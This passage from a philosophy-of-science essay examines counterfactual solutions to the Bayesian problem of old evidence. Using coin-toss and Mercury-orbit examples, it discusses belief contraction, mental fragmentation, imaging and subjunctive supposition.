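Glymour's first example is even worse. His sum covers only the older theories, so the term he drops includes both the new theory and the catch-all. With the same numbers, p*(E) would be 0.005, and the "probability" of general relativity given the anomaly would be 0.2/0.005 = 40.

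A Bayesian can avoid the incoherence by stating that she is comparing only two theories. Given that either general relativity or Newton's theory is true, their priors become 2/7 and 5/7, and the anomaly raises the probability of general relativity to 0.976, the figure in the last column. That figure is correct as a probability conditional on one of the two theories being true, and she is mistaken only if she takes it for her unconditional credence in general relativity.

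Howson tried in 2017 to get more than this. Since Newton's theory was the only rival taken seriously in 1915, he used its likelihood to approximate the likelihood of the anomaly if general relativity is false. With the numbers in the table, the approximation is poor. If general relativity is false, the anomaly has a likelihood of (0.005 + 0.03)/0.8, or about 0.044, so the Bayes factor is about 23, not 100. Even if Newton's theory made the anomaly impossible, the Bayes factor would be only about 27, because of the catch-all. Howson's approximation works only if unknown theories were very unlikely to be true or very unlikely to produce the anomaly, and a physicist would have to judge this without knowing what those theories are. Mayo similarly objects that actual science never has a catch-all of every hypothesis that could explain a result.

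Glymour himself, though, found a way to avoid the incoherence for anyone who already has a value, h, for the earlier credence in E. He starts from present credences, uses Jeffrey's rule to lower the credence in E to h, and then conditions on E. This gives correct and coherent figures for the woman who watched the coin from a distance and is 99 per cent sure of two heads. Her credence that the coin has the 0.8 bias is 0.8 given two heads and 0.3 given any other result. Before the tosses, her credence in two heads was 0.4. The rule therefore lowers her credence in the bias to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, and conditioning on two heads raises it to 0.8.

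The method fails if she is certain of the two heads, because p(T|not-E) is then undefined. It also needs h as an input. Still, it shows that counterfactual credences can be coherent, so the more serious difficulty is whether they have definite values.

### What else has to go

Charles Chihara pressed this difficulty in 1987. *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* (Pregel 2023) explains one of his points, which is that anyone who is certain of E must also be certain of "E or Q", whatever Q is. If she stops being certain of E, it is unclear what her credence in "E or Q" should be. The laws of probability relate it to her credences in E, in Q and in both together, but those are counterfactual too.

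A small example shows what can go wrong. Someone rolled a die while the coin was in the air, and the woman did not see how it landed. We can write down what she knows about the results in two ways:

1. The coin landed heads twice.
2. The coin landed heads twice. The coin landed heads twice or the die landed six.

The two versions are logically equivalent, because the extra sentence in the second follows from the one before it. Deleting "The coin landed heads twice" from the first version leaves nothing, so the Bayes factor for two heads is 4, as it was before the tosses. Deleting it from the second leaves "The coin landed heads twice or the die landed six". Given this sentence, the probability of two heads is 0.64/0.70, or about 0.91, if the bias is 0.8, and 0.16/0.30, or about 0.53, if the bias is 0.4, so the Bayes factor is only about 1.7. If the alternative to two heads were something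 much less likely than a six, the remaining sentence would make her almost certain of two heads again.

The obvious remedy is to remove the extra sentence too, since she believes it only because of the two heads. Howson said that whatever depends logically on E should be removed. But *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (Xu 2025) recounts a harder case from Chihara. Suppose that K contains two propositions, A and B, that entail E together but not separately. To give up E, a person has to give up A, B or both, and logic does not determine which.

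The coin example already has this structure. Let A be the claim that the first toss landed heads and B the claim that the second did. If the woman gives up both, the Bayes factor for two heads is 4. If she gives up only B, the probability of two heads is 0.8 or 0.4, depending on the bias, and the Bayes factor is 2.

According to Xu, Howson replied in 1997 that background knowledge K is not closed under deduction, meaning that it need not contain everything that follows from its members. On this view, K is a set of separate propositions, and a person can remove an anomaly such as Mercury's because it is logically independent of the rest. This works if her knowledge comes as such a list, but Xu thinks the composition of background knowledge is too complicated to assume that it does. A Bayesian faces a further difficulty. Logically equivalent lists have the same probability, so she cannot use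 her credences to determine which list is right.

Huber defines K−{E} without a list, as the logically weakest proposition that gives back K when E is added. There is always exactly one such proposition, "either E is false or K is true", but it is too weak to be useful. Suppose the woman did see the die land six. After removing the two heads in this way, she knows only that either the coin did not land heads twice or the die landed six. The probability of two heads is then about 0.23 if the bias is 0.8 and 0.03 if it is 0.4. The Bayes factor is therefore about 7.4, so knowing how an unrelated die landed would nearly double the apparent strength of the evidence.

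### Whether theories of belief contraction help

Since the 1980s, logicians have been developing theories of belief contraction. They want a rule for giving up one belief, along with enough of the others that it does not follow from what remains. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, reports that logicians have not agreed on a rule that always gives a single result without unwelcome consequences.

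Under one of the best-known rules, due to Peter Gärdenfors, people rank their beliefs by how much information and explanatory power they would lose by giving each one up, and they give up the least valuable first. If the woman ranks her beliefs about the two tosses equally, she gives up both A and B, which seems right. But her ranking may allow her to keep the weaker belief that at least one toss landed heads, and this reduces the Bayes factor to about 2.7.

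Theories of contraction help rule out careless ways of removing E, but they don't determine how strong E is as evidence, because the person has to supply the ranking. In the 2006 edition of their textbook, Howson and Urbach adopted a probabilistic version of contraction and argued that their solution can allow more than one acceptable result.

This variation is not a failure of the probabilities themselves, since each figure for the coin is correct for a different state of knowledge.

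| What she still knows about the tosses | Bayes factor for two heads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| At least one toss landed heads | 2.7 |
| The first toss landed heads | 2 |
| There were two heads or the die landed six | 1.7 |
| The bystander cheered | 1.5 |

The question "How strongly do two heads support the 0.8 bias, given the rest of what she knows?" is therefore incomplete. Everyone completes it the same way for a coin, by leaving out all information about how the tosses turned out, but for Mercury people have to decide which astronomical records count as information about the anomaly.

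### If she would have been dead

Once we have settled what to remove, we must ask, on a literal reading of the proposal, what the person would have believed without it. Eells pointed out that there may be no answer. Perhaps nobody would have formulated T without E. Or knowing E might once have saved the person's life, so if she had been less than certain of it, she would now be dead and have no credences.

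The coin example shows how a defender should respond. Suppose the woman had bet on two heads, and her winnings paid for an operation that saved her life. Without the two heads she would have died and would have no opinion about the coin, yet they still favour the 0.8 bias by a factor of 4. The strength of the evidence depends on how confident it would be reasonable to be on the basis of K−{E}, whether or not anyone could have been in that position.

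Xu describes a subtler case from Patrick Maher, in which the person survives but thinks differently. A successful novelist regards the popularity of his books as important evidence of their literary merit. He knows that many unsuccessful novelists think the public has such poor taste that good books tend not to sell. If he did not know that his books were popular, he might well agree with them. Popularity would then be no evidence of merit by his counterfactual credences, or would even be evidence against it.

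Xu takes this case to show that counterfactual credences can be wrong about what supports what. It does show that we can't work out what supports what by predicting the novelist's psychology. But it is less clear that the novelist's actual judgment is right. He may have adopted a flattering view of readers just because they like him, in which case his counterfactual judgment is more trustworthy. Either way, we have to ask which view of readers is reasonable, and we can't settle that by working out what he would have thought.

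Howson later decided that giving up the literal reading creates too serious a problem for a subjective Bayesian, and he gave an argument based on scoring rules, which penalise inaccurate forecasts. On a common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. In Howson's earlier Mercury calculation, p*(E) was 0.505. A physicist who is certain of the anomaly and announces this figure as her forecast expects a penalty of 0.495², or about 0.245. If she announced 1, she would expect no penalty, so by her own expectations she should change her figure to 1.

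The argument is correct about forecasts, but p*(E) is neither a forecast nor a price at which she should bet. It is still a problem for subjective Bayesians, because they say that probabilities are beliefs and p*(E) is not one of her beliefs.

### Beliefs that people hold because of E

Pregel's strongest objection, which also goes back to Chihara, concerns beliefs that do not logically depend on E but that nobody would hold if E had remained unknown. Scientists who observe something surprising may run further experiments to check it, understand it better or look for similar effects elsewhere. Without an anomaly to check, Doolittle would hardly have recalculated Mercury's orbit in 1912, and nobody would have spent years looking for Vulcan.

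Pregel argues that a physicist has two ways to remove everything of this kind. She can go back to the moment just before anyone observed E, but what scientists believed in 1859 was nothing like what Einstein believed in 1915. Or she can construct an alternative history of science in which nobody discovered the anomaly, which seems practically impossible.

A related worry is that what is left in K might make E very probable even if it does not entail E. Howson replied that the new theory then has no special advantage in explaining E, and that it is correct to conclude that E gives the theory little support. Xu reports this reply and compares it with Alan Musgrave's remark that a known fact may not support a new theory if the old theory could also predict or explain it.

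This is right when an older theory makes E probable, as Newton's would have done if astronomers had found Vulcan. But a record of the search for Vulcan is different, because it makes the anomaly probable whichever theory of gravity is true, without explaining it. The bystander's cheer likewise makes two heads probable on either bias without explaining them. If a physicist kept such records, she would conclude that Mercury's orbit hardly supports general relativity, merely because astronomers had written about the anomaly.

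A better reply is that, without imagining an alternative history, she can leave the records out of the background, as she leaves out the cheer, and keep the masses, distances and laws she needs for the calculation. This is close to what Howson did in 2017. Pregel thinks the best defence is that scientists do something like this in practice, perhaps by rules of thumb. He then asks, reasonably, how these rules work and whether they are still Bayesian. Nobody seems to have answered him in detail.

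Xu describes a proposal by the Chinese philosophers Chen Xiaoping and Li Hongqin, and later Zhang Jianfeng, to remove the old theory rather than E. They argue that when a theory is well established, scientists set an anomaly aside and keep taking the theory for granted. When a rival appears, the old theory becomes one hypothesis among others, and the two compete to explain the anomaly. This is an attractive description of how scientists behave, but the proposal works only if the anomaly was not already part of the background. If someone is already certain of the anomaly, removing an old theory such as Newton's leaves p(E) at 1, and the original problem remains.

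Xu also asks how anyone could find out what a counterfactual credence is, and appeals to Wesley Salmon's principle that a concept of probability is useless if we cannot, even in principle, find out what the probabilities are. Peter Brössel and Huber add that conditioning does not tell people how to get from their actual credences to counterfactual ones. This is a real gap, because becoming certain of E destroys information. Suppose two people are both certain that a coin landed heads twice, and both have a credence of 0.8 that the coin's bias is 0.8. One may have started at 0.5 and learned from the tosses, while the other may have started at 0.8 and believed that a magnet would produce two heads whatever the bias. They now have the same credences in the bias and the result, but the Bayes factor is 4 for the first person and 1 for the second.

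A rough value is often enough, however. Suppose a physicist gives general relativity a counterfactual prior of 0.1 and can say only that the Bayes factor for Mercury is somewhere between 50 and 1,000. The probability of the theory then rises to between 0.85 and 0.99, so she can say that the evidence is strong without having a definite number. She could not say this if she were unable to decide whether to keep the records of the search for Vulcan, because keeping them could bring the factor down almost to 1.

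Xu concludes that the counterfactual strategy only disguises old evidence as new, and that Bayesians should stop identifying confirmation with an increase in credence. Glymour had reached much the same conclusion. He thought that support depends on a structural connection between theory and evidence, and that degrees of belief are at best a by-product of that connection. But he also said that none of his arguments was decisive against the Bayesian approach.

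### Mixing today's odds with counterfactual likelihoods

Combining counterfactual likelihoods with present credences counts the evidence twice, even if the likelihoods are sound. The woman's odds of 4 to 1 on the 0.8 bias already take the two heads into account. Multiplying them by the Bayes factor of 4 gives 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94 when the correct one is 0.8. Repeating the step would give 64 to 1, and she could become as confident as she liked without another toss. So both p*(T) and p*(E|T) have to be counterfactual.

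She can sometimes find p*(T) by working backwards. Dividing her present odds of 4 by the Bayes factor of 4 gives odds of 1, the correct counterfactual odds. Similarly, a physicist today who has a credence of 0.99 in general relativity and thinks the evidence from Mercury favours it by a factor of 100 can infer that her credence would be about 0.5 without that evidence.

But this works only if her present credence already takes proper account of the evidence. Someone who first heard of general relativity in 1915 might have given it a credence of 0.2 while knowing about the anomaly. If the 0.2 already reflected the anomaly, multiplying by the Bayes factor would count the anomaly twice, but if it did not, leaving the factor out would ignore it. She cannot tell which is the case from the number alone, so she has to judge separately how plausible the theory is without the anomaly.

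### Whether the likelihoods are enough

One response is to do without p*(T) and report only the Bayes factor. Mayo supposes that subjective Bayesians in statistics do this. She thinks subtraction can work in formal statistics, where one can treat the data as one possible outcome of a known procedure, but not in historical cases like Mercury.

This response succeeds for precise hypotheses about coins and dice. It avoids the double counting and makes the objections about a person's life history irrelevant. But it leaves open what else to remove, since every figure from 4 to 1.5 in the table above is a ratio of likelihoods. It also works only for comparisons between particular theories, because asking how likely the anomaly is if general relativity is false brings back the priors and the catch-all.

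### A mind with separate compartments

Fleisher offers a different way to keep the credences without counterfactuals. He proposes that a person's mind is divided into fragments, each with its own credences and background knowledge, and that she uses different fragments for different tasks.

There are independent reasons to think that some people are hard to describe with a single set of credences. David Lewis recalled that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could not have acted on all three beliefs at once, but he could use different ones on different occasions. Similarly, someone who cannot think of a country with three u's in its name may agree at once that Uruguay is one.

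On Fleisher's view, a physicist assessing how strongly the anomaly in Mercury's orbit supports general relativity creates a mental fragment whose background knowledge omits the anomaly. Her credence in the anomaly is below 1 in that fragment, so the anomaly can raise her credence in the theory in the ordinary way. She remains certain of the anomaly in the fragment she uses to teach astronomy. These credences belong to actual parts of her mind, so they do not depend on what she would have believed if she had never heard of Mercury, or on whether she would have been alive.

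Without a restriction, an agent could make anything count as evidence by choosing a convenient fragment. Fleisher therefore requires the initial credences behind her fragments to be the same, or at least similar. For the background knowledge, he suggests either a theory of contraction or an objective ranking of what is relevant to the task. He prefers the more permissive version, which uses similar initial credences and contraction, and he accepts that it may allow several sets K−{E}.

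This deals with Eells's cases but leaves open what to remove. A fragment that keeps the first toss gives a Bayes factor of 2, one that keeps neither toss gives 4, and the permissive version may allow both. Fleisher himself says that Howson and Urbach's later view, with its own theory of contraction, is formally the same as one version of his. He differs in taking the reduced credences to be real.

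I doubt that a physicist assessing Mercury's orbit is in the same position as Lewis or the person who cannot think of Uruguay. Lewis was not aware of the conflict in his beliefs, and the other person has failed to remember something. The physicist has forgotten nothing, and may have the figure of 43 arcseconds on the desk in front of her. Fleisher replies that the physicist limits her background knowledge on purpose, to give the theory a fair hearing. But he also says that credences explain how people bet. If someone interrupted her during the assessment and offered her even odds that the anomaly was real, she would take the bet at once.

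## Whether "if T were true" means adding a belief or imagining another world

Subtraction changes what a person knows and then brings in the theory by ordinary conditioning. Sprenger instead supposes that T is true and lets the supposition overrule what the person knows. Whether this can make a known fact less than certain depends on what supposing a theory involves, and English has two ways of doing it. Ernest Adams illustrated them with two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

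1. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
2. If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful unless a second assassin was standing by. The first sentence involves indicative supposition, in which we add "Oswald didn't do it" to what we already believe and keep the rest. The second involves subjunctive supposition, in which we imagine that events went differently and may give up known facts, including that anybody killed Kennedy. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, models the first kind with the ratio formula and marks the second with a double stroke, so that p(E||T) is the probability E would have if T were true.

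Ramsey's test uses indicative supposition, so it gives known evidence a probability of 1. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, quotes Robert Stalnaker's extension of the test to suppositions we believe to be false, in which we add the supposition to our beliefs and then make whatever changes are needed for consistency. We would then give up beliefs that conflict with T, as Sprenger wants, but keep the rest. A known fact would therefore have a likelihood of 0 on theories that rule it out and 1 on all the others.

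To get 0.16 for two heads given the 0.4 bias, supposing T has to change the probabilities of facts that T does not contradict. Ordinary speech gives some support to the idea that we reason about evidence this way. In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) describes a doctor who says that the problem isn't the liver, because the blood test was normal and a liver problem would have shown up in it. In another example, someone sees squashed flowers below a window and concludes that a prisoner jumped, because the flowers would have been squashed if he had. Edgington is inclined to think that such inferences are the main reason counterfactual judgements matter. Schwarz, by contrast, assigns hypothesis testing to indicative supposition, and planning, explanation and questions of blame to subjunctive supposition.

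Both have a point. Before anyone looks at the flowers, "if he jumped, they are squashed" is a useful prediction. Once we have seen that they are squashed, the sentence is trivially acceptable, whatever we think the prisoner did, and we switch to "would have been". We still need to determine whether this "would" expresses the same kind of supposition as Adams's second sentence.

### Dethier's objection

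Dethier argues that Sprenger's derivation depends on confusing the two kinds of supposition. If supposing T can mean setting aside what we know, the derivation shows at most that the model's probability equals p(E||T). Bayesian updating uses p(E|T), which can be very different from p(E||T).

His first example concerns the Warren Commission, which investigated Kennedy's assassination. Suppose someone hasn't heard what the Commission concluded but is fairly confident that Oswald was guilty. Let T be the hypothesis that Oswald did not kill Kennedy, and E the proposition that the Commission said he did not. Then p(E|T) is fairly high, because if Oswald is in fact innocent, the Commission may well have found this out. But p(E||T) is low, because if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, there would probably have been no assassination and no Commission.

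The second example comes from climate science. Attribution studies estimate how much of the observed warming humans have caused, and in Bayesian versions the estimate is the value with the highest posterior probability. Let T be the hypothesis that humans are not responsible for the warming, and let E be a pattern in the data that a large increase in the Sun's output would produce. If humans are in fact not responsible, something else must have caused the warming, so E is fairly likely. But if humans had not been responsible, there would have been no climate change to explain, so E would have been unlikely.

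One of two rejoinders Dethier considers is that Sprenger could drop the subjunctive element and let T add to our knowledge without overruling it. The derivation would then work, but not for the idealised models that Sprenger wants to cover. We know that some of those models' assumptions are false, so adding them to our knowledge produces a contradiction. This rejoinder would also restore the likelihood of 1 for old evidence.

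Alternatively, Sprenger could accept that his likelihoods are subjunctive. The second half of his paper comes close to this by making every probability relative to a model. Dethier replies that the account would then cover only what we should believe in certain non-actual worlds, and it's unclear why that should matter for confirming hypotheses in the actual one. He adds that Sprenger may not need the derivation, since how far a model should guide our beliefs depends on how well it fits the system under study.

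In a footnote, Dethier exempts Garber's strategy for the static problem, which makes sense only because subjunctive and indicative probabilities differ. The exemption is narrow, because Garber supposes that we did not know E, whereas Sprenger supposes that T is true. The footnote therefore allows for subtraction, but it doesn't show that subjunctively supposing T gives the right likelihood.

### Moving probability to the nearest worlds

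To find p(E||T) for the coin, we need a rule for subjunctive supposition. The best-known one is imaging, which David Lewis introduced and Peter Gärdenfors generalised. Think of a person's credence as spread over possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. Conditioning on T deletes the worlds where T is false. Imaging instead moves the probability of each world where T is false to the nearest world where T is true, or divides it among several such worlds. Thus

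p(E||T) = the sum, over all worlds w, of p(w) × the share of w's probability that ends up on worlds where E is true.

Schwarz's *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* gives an example from the banking crisis. We are confident that the government bailed out the banks and that they survived. If we learned that there had been no bailout, we would conclude that the government had only pretended to bail them out and that they had survived anyway. But if there had been no bailout, some of them would almost certainly have failed. Imaging gets this result by moving our credence from the bailout worlds to similar worlds without a bailout, where banks fail.

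The usual versions of imaging assume that a world where T is already true is nearest to itself, so it keeps its probability. Philosophers call this assumption centring. It has an awkward consequence for known evidence. If a person is certain of E, then E is true in every world to which she gives any credence. The worlds where T is true have a total probability of p(T). They keep all of it, and E is true in all of them. Whatever happens to the rest,

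p(E||T) ≥ p(T).

The woman who has seen two heads has a credence of 0.8 that the bias is 0.8 and 0.2 that it is 0.4. Imaging therefore gives two heads a probability of at least 0.8 on the first hypothesis and at least 0.2 on the second. In the model, the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.16, so imaging gives the wrong figure for both.

The exact likelihoods depend on where the moved probability goes. If the nearest worlds with a different bias still have two heads, both likelihoods are 1 and the original problem returns. If the moved probability is instead divided according to the chances in the new worlds, the likelihood is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.328 for the 0.4 bias and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.928 for the 0.8 bias. The ratio is then about 2.8 instead of 4, and it changes with the person's present opinion of the coin.

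| Present credence in the 0.8 bias | p(two heads \|\| 0.4 bias) | p(two heads \|\| 0.8 bias) | Ratio in favour of the 0.8 bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.928 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.676 | 0.74 |

For someone who still thinks the 0.8 bias improbable, two heads would count against it, which is absurd. The same problem arises with Mercury. If an astronomer in 1910 was certain of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and had a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory, perhaps because she expected someone to find hidden matter, then the anomaly would be at least 0.9 probable on that theory. But astronomers regarded the anomaly as a serious problem for Newton's theory.

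Imaging also gives bad results for evidence that nobody has seen yet. In a version of Dethier's first example with invented numbers, someone has a credence of 0.95 that Oswald was guilty, and thinks the Commission had a probability of 0.5 of clearing him if he was innocent and 0.05 if he was guilty. Learning that it cleared him should favour innocence by a factor of 10. But if we use imaging, and assume that without Oswald there would have been no assassination and so no Commission, the probability that the Commission would have cleared him is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 if he had been innocent and 0.05 if he had been guilty. A report that cleared Oswald would therefore favour guilt by a factor of 2.

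The example supports Dethier more strongly than he claims. He shows that the two kinds of likelihood differ, and the calculation shows that the subjunctive one can give the wrong direction of support. This is because imaging starts from what we now think happened and works out what a change would have led to. But when we test a theory, we want to know what to expect if the theory has been true all along.

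### Supposing the theory from an earlier standpoint

The obvious repair is to suppose T as of a time before E. *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2021) describes two accounts of this kind. On the first, our present confidence that E would have happened if T had been true should equal our credence in E given T at an earlier time when it was still open whether T was true. Adams and Edgington both explored this account and rejected it. The account explains the Oswald sentences, because shortly before the assassination it was very improbable that anyone else would kill Kennedy. For the coin, it gives 0.64 and 0.16.

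Edgington rejects it because we can learn something relevant later. In her example, she fails to leave home before noon and regrets it, because she thinks she would have been on time for the doctor. When she arrives late, the receptionist tells her that most of the trains were cancelled. She should now think that she would have been late even if she had left before noon, but her earlier credence does not reflect the cancellations. A likelihood has to respond to such discoveries too. If the woman learns that a hidden magnet controlled the coin, the credence she had before the tosses no longer measures how strongly two heads support either bias. In Einstein's case, there was no earlier credence to use.

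Brian Skyrms replaced the earlier credence with an earlier chance. On his account, p(E||T) is the chance E had, given T, at the relevant past time. If we don't know that chance, we average the possible values, weighted by our present credences. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, gives the example of an unflipped coin. If its chance of heads was either 30 or 60 per cent, and we think both equally likely, we should be 45 per cent confident that it would have landed heads if flipped. Because the weights are present credences, later discoveries about the trains or the magnet can change the result.

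This looks like what the counterfactual reading needs. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads with a 0.4 bias was 0.16, and nothing anyone saw afterwards changes what it was. But many philosophers think the account is wrong about ordinary counterfactuals because it ignores known outcomes. The standard counterexample is Morgenbesser's coin. Someone invites you to bet on heads and you decline. The coin, which is fair and truly random, lands heads. It seems right to say that you would have won if you had bet, although the earlier chance of winning was a half.

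Schwarz adds the case of a cat that spent the night in one of two rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation was 0.99 in the first room and 0.98 in the second. In the morning the cat comes out unharmed. On Skyrms's account, our confidence that it would have survived if it had stayed in the second room should be 0.02. Schwarz thinks it should be much higher, because the cat may well have been in that room, and it did survive.

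If these judgements are right, "how likely would E be if T were true?" is a poor way to put the Bayesian's question. When we judge ordinary counterfactuals, we often take account of how things turned out, but a likelihood must not depend on whether E happened. Skyrms's chances may be a poor guide to what we should say about the cat, but they fit the coin hypotheses perfectly.

Edgington proposes a middle course. In her example, her car breaks down on the way to the airport, and she tells the mechanic that she would have been halfway to Paris if she had caught her plane. He has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and tells her that she would have been dead. The crash was very unlikely in advance, but it happened, and her absence did not cause it. So Edgington takes the earlier chance and updates it on later facts that bear on the outcome and don't causally depend on the supposition.

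This also works well as a rule about evidence. A friend who knows about the crash and is surprised to see her can infer that she missed the plane. The evidence is that she is alive, and the crash is background knowledge. In the coin example, the two heads depend causally on the bias and the bystander's cheer depends on the two heads, so the rule removes both. It keeps the hidden magnet, which does not depend on the bias. The rule partly answers what else to remove along with E, a question that subtraction left open.

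Requiring causal independence isn't quite right even for planes. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, imagines that the plane crashed because it was overloaded. Edgington's weight would have made the overloading slightly worse, so the crash is not causally independent of whether she was on board, but we still want to take the crash into account.

The difficulty is much greater for theories like general relativity. A law of gravity does not become true at a certain time, so there is no moment just before it to return to, and Schwarz leaves such undated suppositions aside. Nearly everything in the solar system depends on how gravity works, including the distances that a physicist needs for her calculation. Schultheis points out that a supposition violating the actual laws of nature has a chance of 0, so the chance of anything given that supposition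 is undefined unless we add further rules for defining it. If general relativity is true, Newton's theory is such a supposition. We therefore can't use past chances to work out how probable Mercury's anomaly would be on Newton's theory, although this is the likelihood Bayesians have found hardest to determine.

The last option is to keep imaging but give up centring. Leitgeb's theory of counterfactuals does without centring. A world where the coin has a 0.4 bias and landed heads twice would then keep only a share of its probability on two-heads worlds, and we could set this share at 0.16, the chance of two heads. Schwarz's post shows that Skyrms's account is imaging with the shares chosen in this way. This removes the lower bound and recovers the model's likelihood.

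The blog post *Supposing the truth* explains a drawback of giving up centring. Suppose you saw someone toss a fair coin and saw it land heads. How confident should you be that it landed heads, on the supposition that someone tossed it? The post argues for 1, because supposing something is a way of revising your opinions to make room for it, and if you are already certain of it, there is nothing to revise. Without centring, the answer falls to a half. Anyone who wants the model's likelihood has to accept this kind of drop, because even a person who is certain of the 0.8 bias needs 0.64 as the likelihood of two heads. But then her opinion changes because she sets aside what she saw, not because she supposes T, which she already believes.

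### Whether a known result is admissible

Sprenger gets his likelihood by applying the chance-credence principle inside worlds where T is true. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) explains that Lewis's version of the principle governs the credences of a "superbaby", an imaginary person with no evidence. The principle still holds if she supposes further facts along with the chance, provided they are admissible.

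Admissible information bears on the event only through the event's chance. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis imagines a coin that has landed heads 86 times in 100 tosses. If you are somehow still sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50 per cent, the principle recommends a credence of 50 per cent. The record was a reason to doubt that chance, but once you take the chance as given, the record is no further evidence about the toss. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* illustrates when the principle does not apply with a reliable crystal ball that shows the next toss landing heads. After seeing this, you should be nearly certain of heads, whatever the chance.

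Seeing the coin land is at least as informative as looking into a crystal ball, so the principle does not support a credence of 0.16 for someone who still knows about the two heads. Schwarz has asked whether real evidence, as opposed to a mere assumption, can ever be inadmissible. One reason to doubt that it can is that chances change. On the usual view, the chance of two heads is 1 once the coin has landed that way, so the principle needs no exception if we apply it to the current chance. But it then gives a credence of 1, which does not help Sprenger.

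Sprenger suggests that if background information ever interfered with the principle, we could consider only the supposed worlds where it doesn't. But the interference comes from what the woman knows, and considering fewer worlds doesn't remove that knowledge. She would have to reason as if she had not seen the tosses, which is the same as subtracting them from what she knows.

Schultheis uses a version of the principle, taken from Ned Hall, that makes this explicit. We condition the chance function on all our evidence and adopt the resulting probabilities, with no admissibility clause. The chance of two heads, given two heads, is 1. For counterfactuals, Schultheis conditions only on the evidence that we hold fixed when we make the supposition. This would yield 0.16 if we do not hold the two heads fixed. She relies on an intuitive understanding of what we hold fixed, and suggests Edgington's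 causal test for readers who want something more definite. So we must decide what evidence to remove before we can get the number from the principle.

### Probabilities of counterfactual sentences

When E is a chancy event, p(E||T) is hard to interpret as the probability of the sentence "if T were true, E would be true". On Lewis's theory, "if the coin had had a 0.4 bias, it would have landed heads twice" is true only if the coin lands heads twice in all the nearest worlds with that bias. With centring, each world where the bias really is 0.4 is its own nearest world, so the sentence is true there. It is false in the other worlds if both outcomes occur among the nearest worlds with that bias. The woman should therefore give the sentence a probability of 0.2, while p(E||T) was 0.328 when the moved probability followed the chances. Schwarz's post proves that, on these truth conditions, the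 probability of the sentence can never exceed p(E||T).

A group of proofs known as triviality results suggests that the problem is general. They show that equating the probability of a conditional with some conditional probability has absurd consequences. Schultheis has a short proof against Skyrms's account, read as a claim about sentences. Let C be the sentence "if someone had tossed the coin twice, it would have landed heads twice", said of a coin that nobody tossed. The proof has four steps:

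1. If you are certain of C, the expected chance of two heads must be 1, so you must be certain that the chance is 1.
2. If you are certain that C is false, you must be certain that the chance is 0.
3. So learning C would make you certain that the chance is 1, and learning that C is false would make you certain that it is not 1. Your present credence that the chance is 1 must therefore equal your credence in C.
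4. By Skyrms's account, your credence in C is the expected chance. The expected chance can equal your credence that the chance is 1 only if you are certain that the chance is either 0 or 1.

But we can be certain that a coin has a 0.16 chance of landing heads twice. Our credence in C should then be 0.16, and our credence that the chance is 1 should be 0.

Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up. Schultheis argues that the sentence's meaning depends on the information we hold fixed, so a person who learns C may then express a different proposition with the same words. The proof also assumes that a reasonable set of credences remains reasonable after conditioning on anything possible, and van Fraassen (2024) examines whether we have to accept this. Leitgeb keeps truth conditions but counts a counterfactual as true when the relevant chance is very high. On his view, someone who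 knows the chance was 0.16 should be certain that C is false, but still accept it to degree 0.16 in a second sense. He gives his own triviality proof that the two degrees can't always agree.

Schwarz examines the proofs by Leitgeb, Robert Williams and Rachael Briggs, and concludes that none refutes the equation of p(E||T) with the probability of the sentence. Leitgeb's proof, for example, applies Skyrms's account to someone who knows everything about the world, including the outcomes, and such a person has inadmissible information. But Lewis in effect proved in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* that the equation can hold for every set of credences only if each world settles exactly one outcome for each supposition. There would then have to be a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Schwarz sees no formal obstacle to such facts but doubts that there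 are any.

Edgington draws the opposite lesson, that counterfactuals have no truth values and our confidence in one is a conditional probability that belongs to an earlier or hypothetical state of belief. Hájek objects that these numbers may not be probabilities. The laws of probability include a rule for adding the probabilities of incompatible sentences, and it is unclear when two sentences without truth values are incompatible. You also can't use the numbers to guide bets in the usual way. If you know that nobody rolled a die at noon, you may be 5/6 confident that it would have landed above 1, but you would pay nothing for a bet that is void unless someone rolled it.

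Neither objection seriously weakens the counterfactual reading of the likelihood. Hájek grants that incompatibility makes sense under a single supposition, and a Bayesian only needs to compare outcomes under one theory at a time. If the coin's bias is 0.4, two heads and any other result are incompatible, and their probabilities of 0.16 and 0.84 sum to 1. A likelihood need not be a betting price, as we saw with the woman who sold a bet at 16 cents. A Bayesian also doesn't need a sentence about what would have happened to be true or false. The triviality results are a reason not to read the likelihood as the probability of such a sentence, but they are not a reason to stop using the likelihood.

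Bradley's own account shows how much the choice of a theory of counterfactuals matters. He says our confidence in a counterfactual should equal the conditional credence we expect of an ideal expert, who at each moment knows everything that anyone could know by then. Once Morgenbesser's coin has landed, the expert knows the result. Anyone who knows both T and E must therefore be certain that E would have been true if T had been. Bradley counts this as a strength because it gives the right verdict on the coin. But for a physicist who was certain of a theory, his account would make every known fact equally likely on that theory.

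### Whether subjunctive likelihoods fit Bayes's theorem

For any one theory, imaging produces a set of probabilities that obeys the ordinary laws. Bayes's theorem needs more than this, because it combines the likelihoods of several theories with their priors. The likelihoods, weighted by the priors, have to add up to p(E). For the woman who has seen two heads, the imaging likelihoods give

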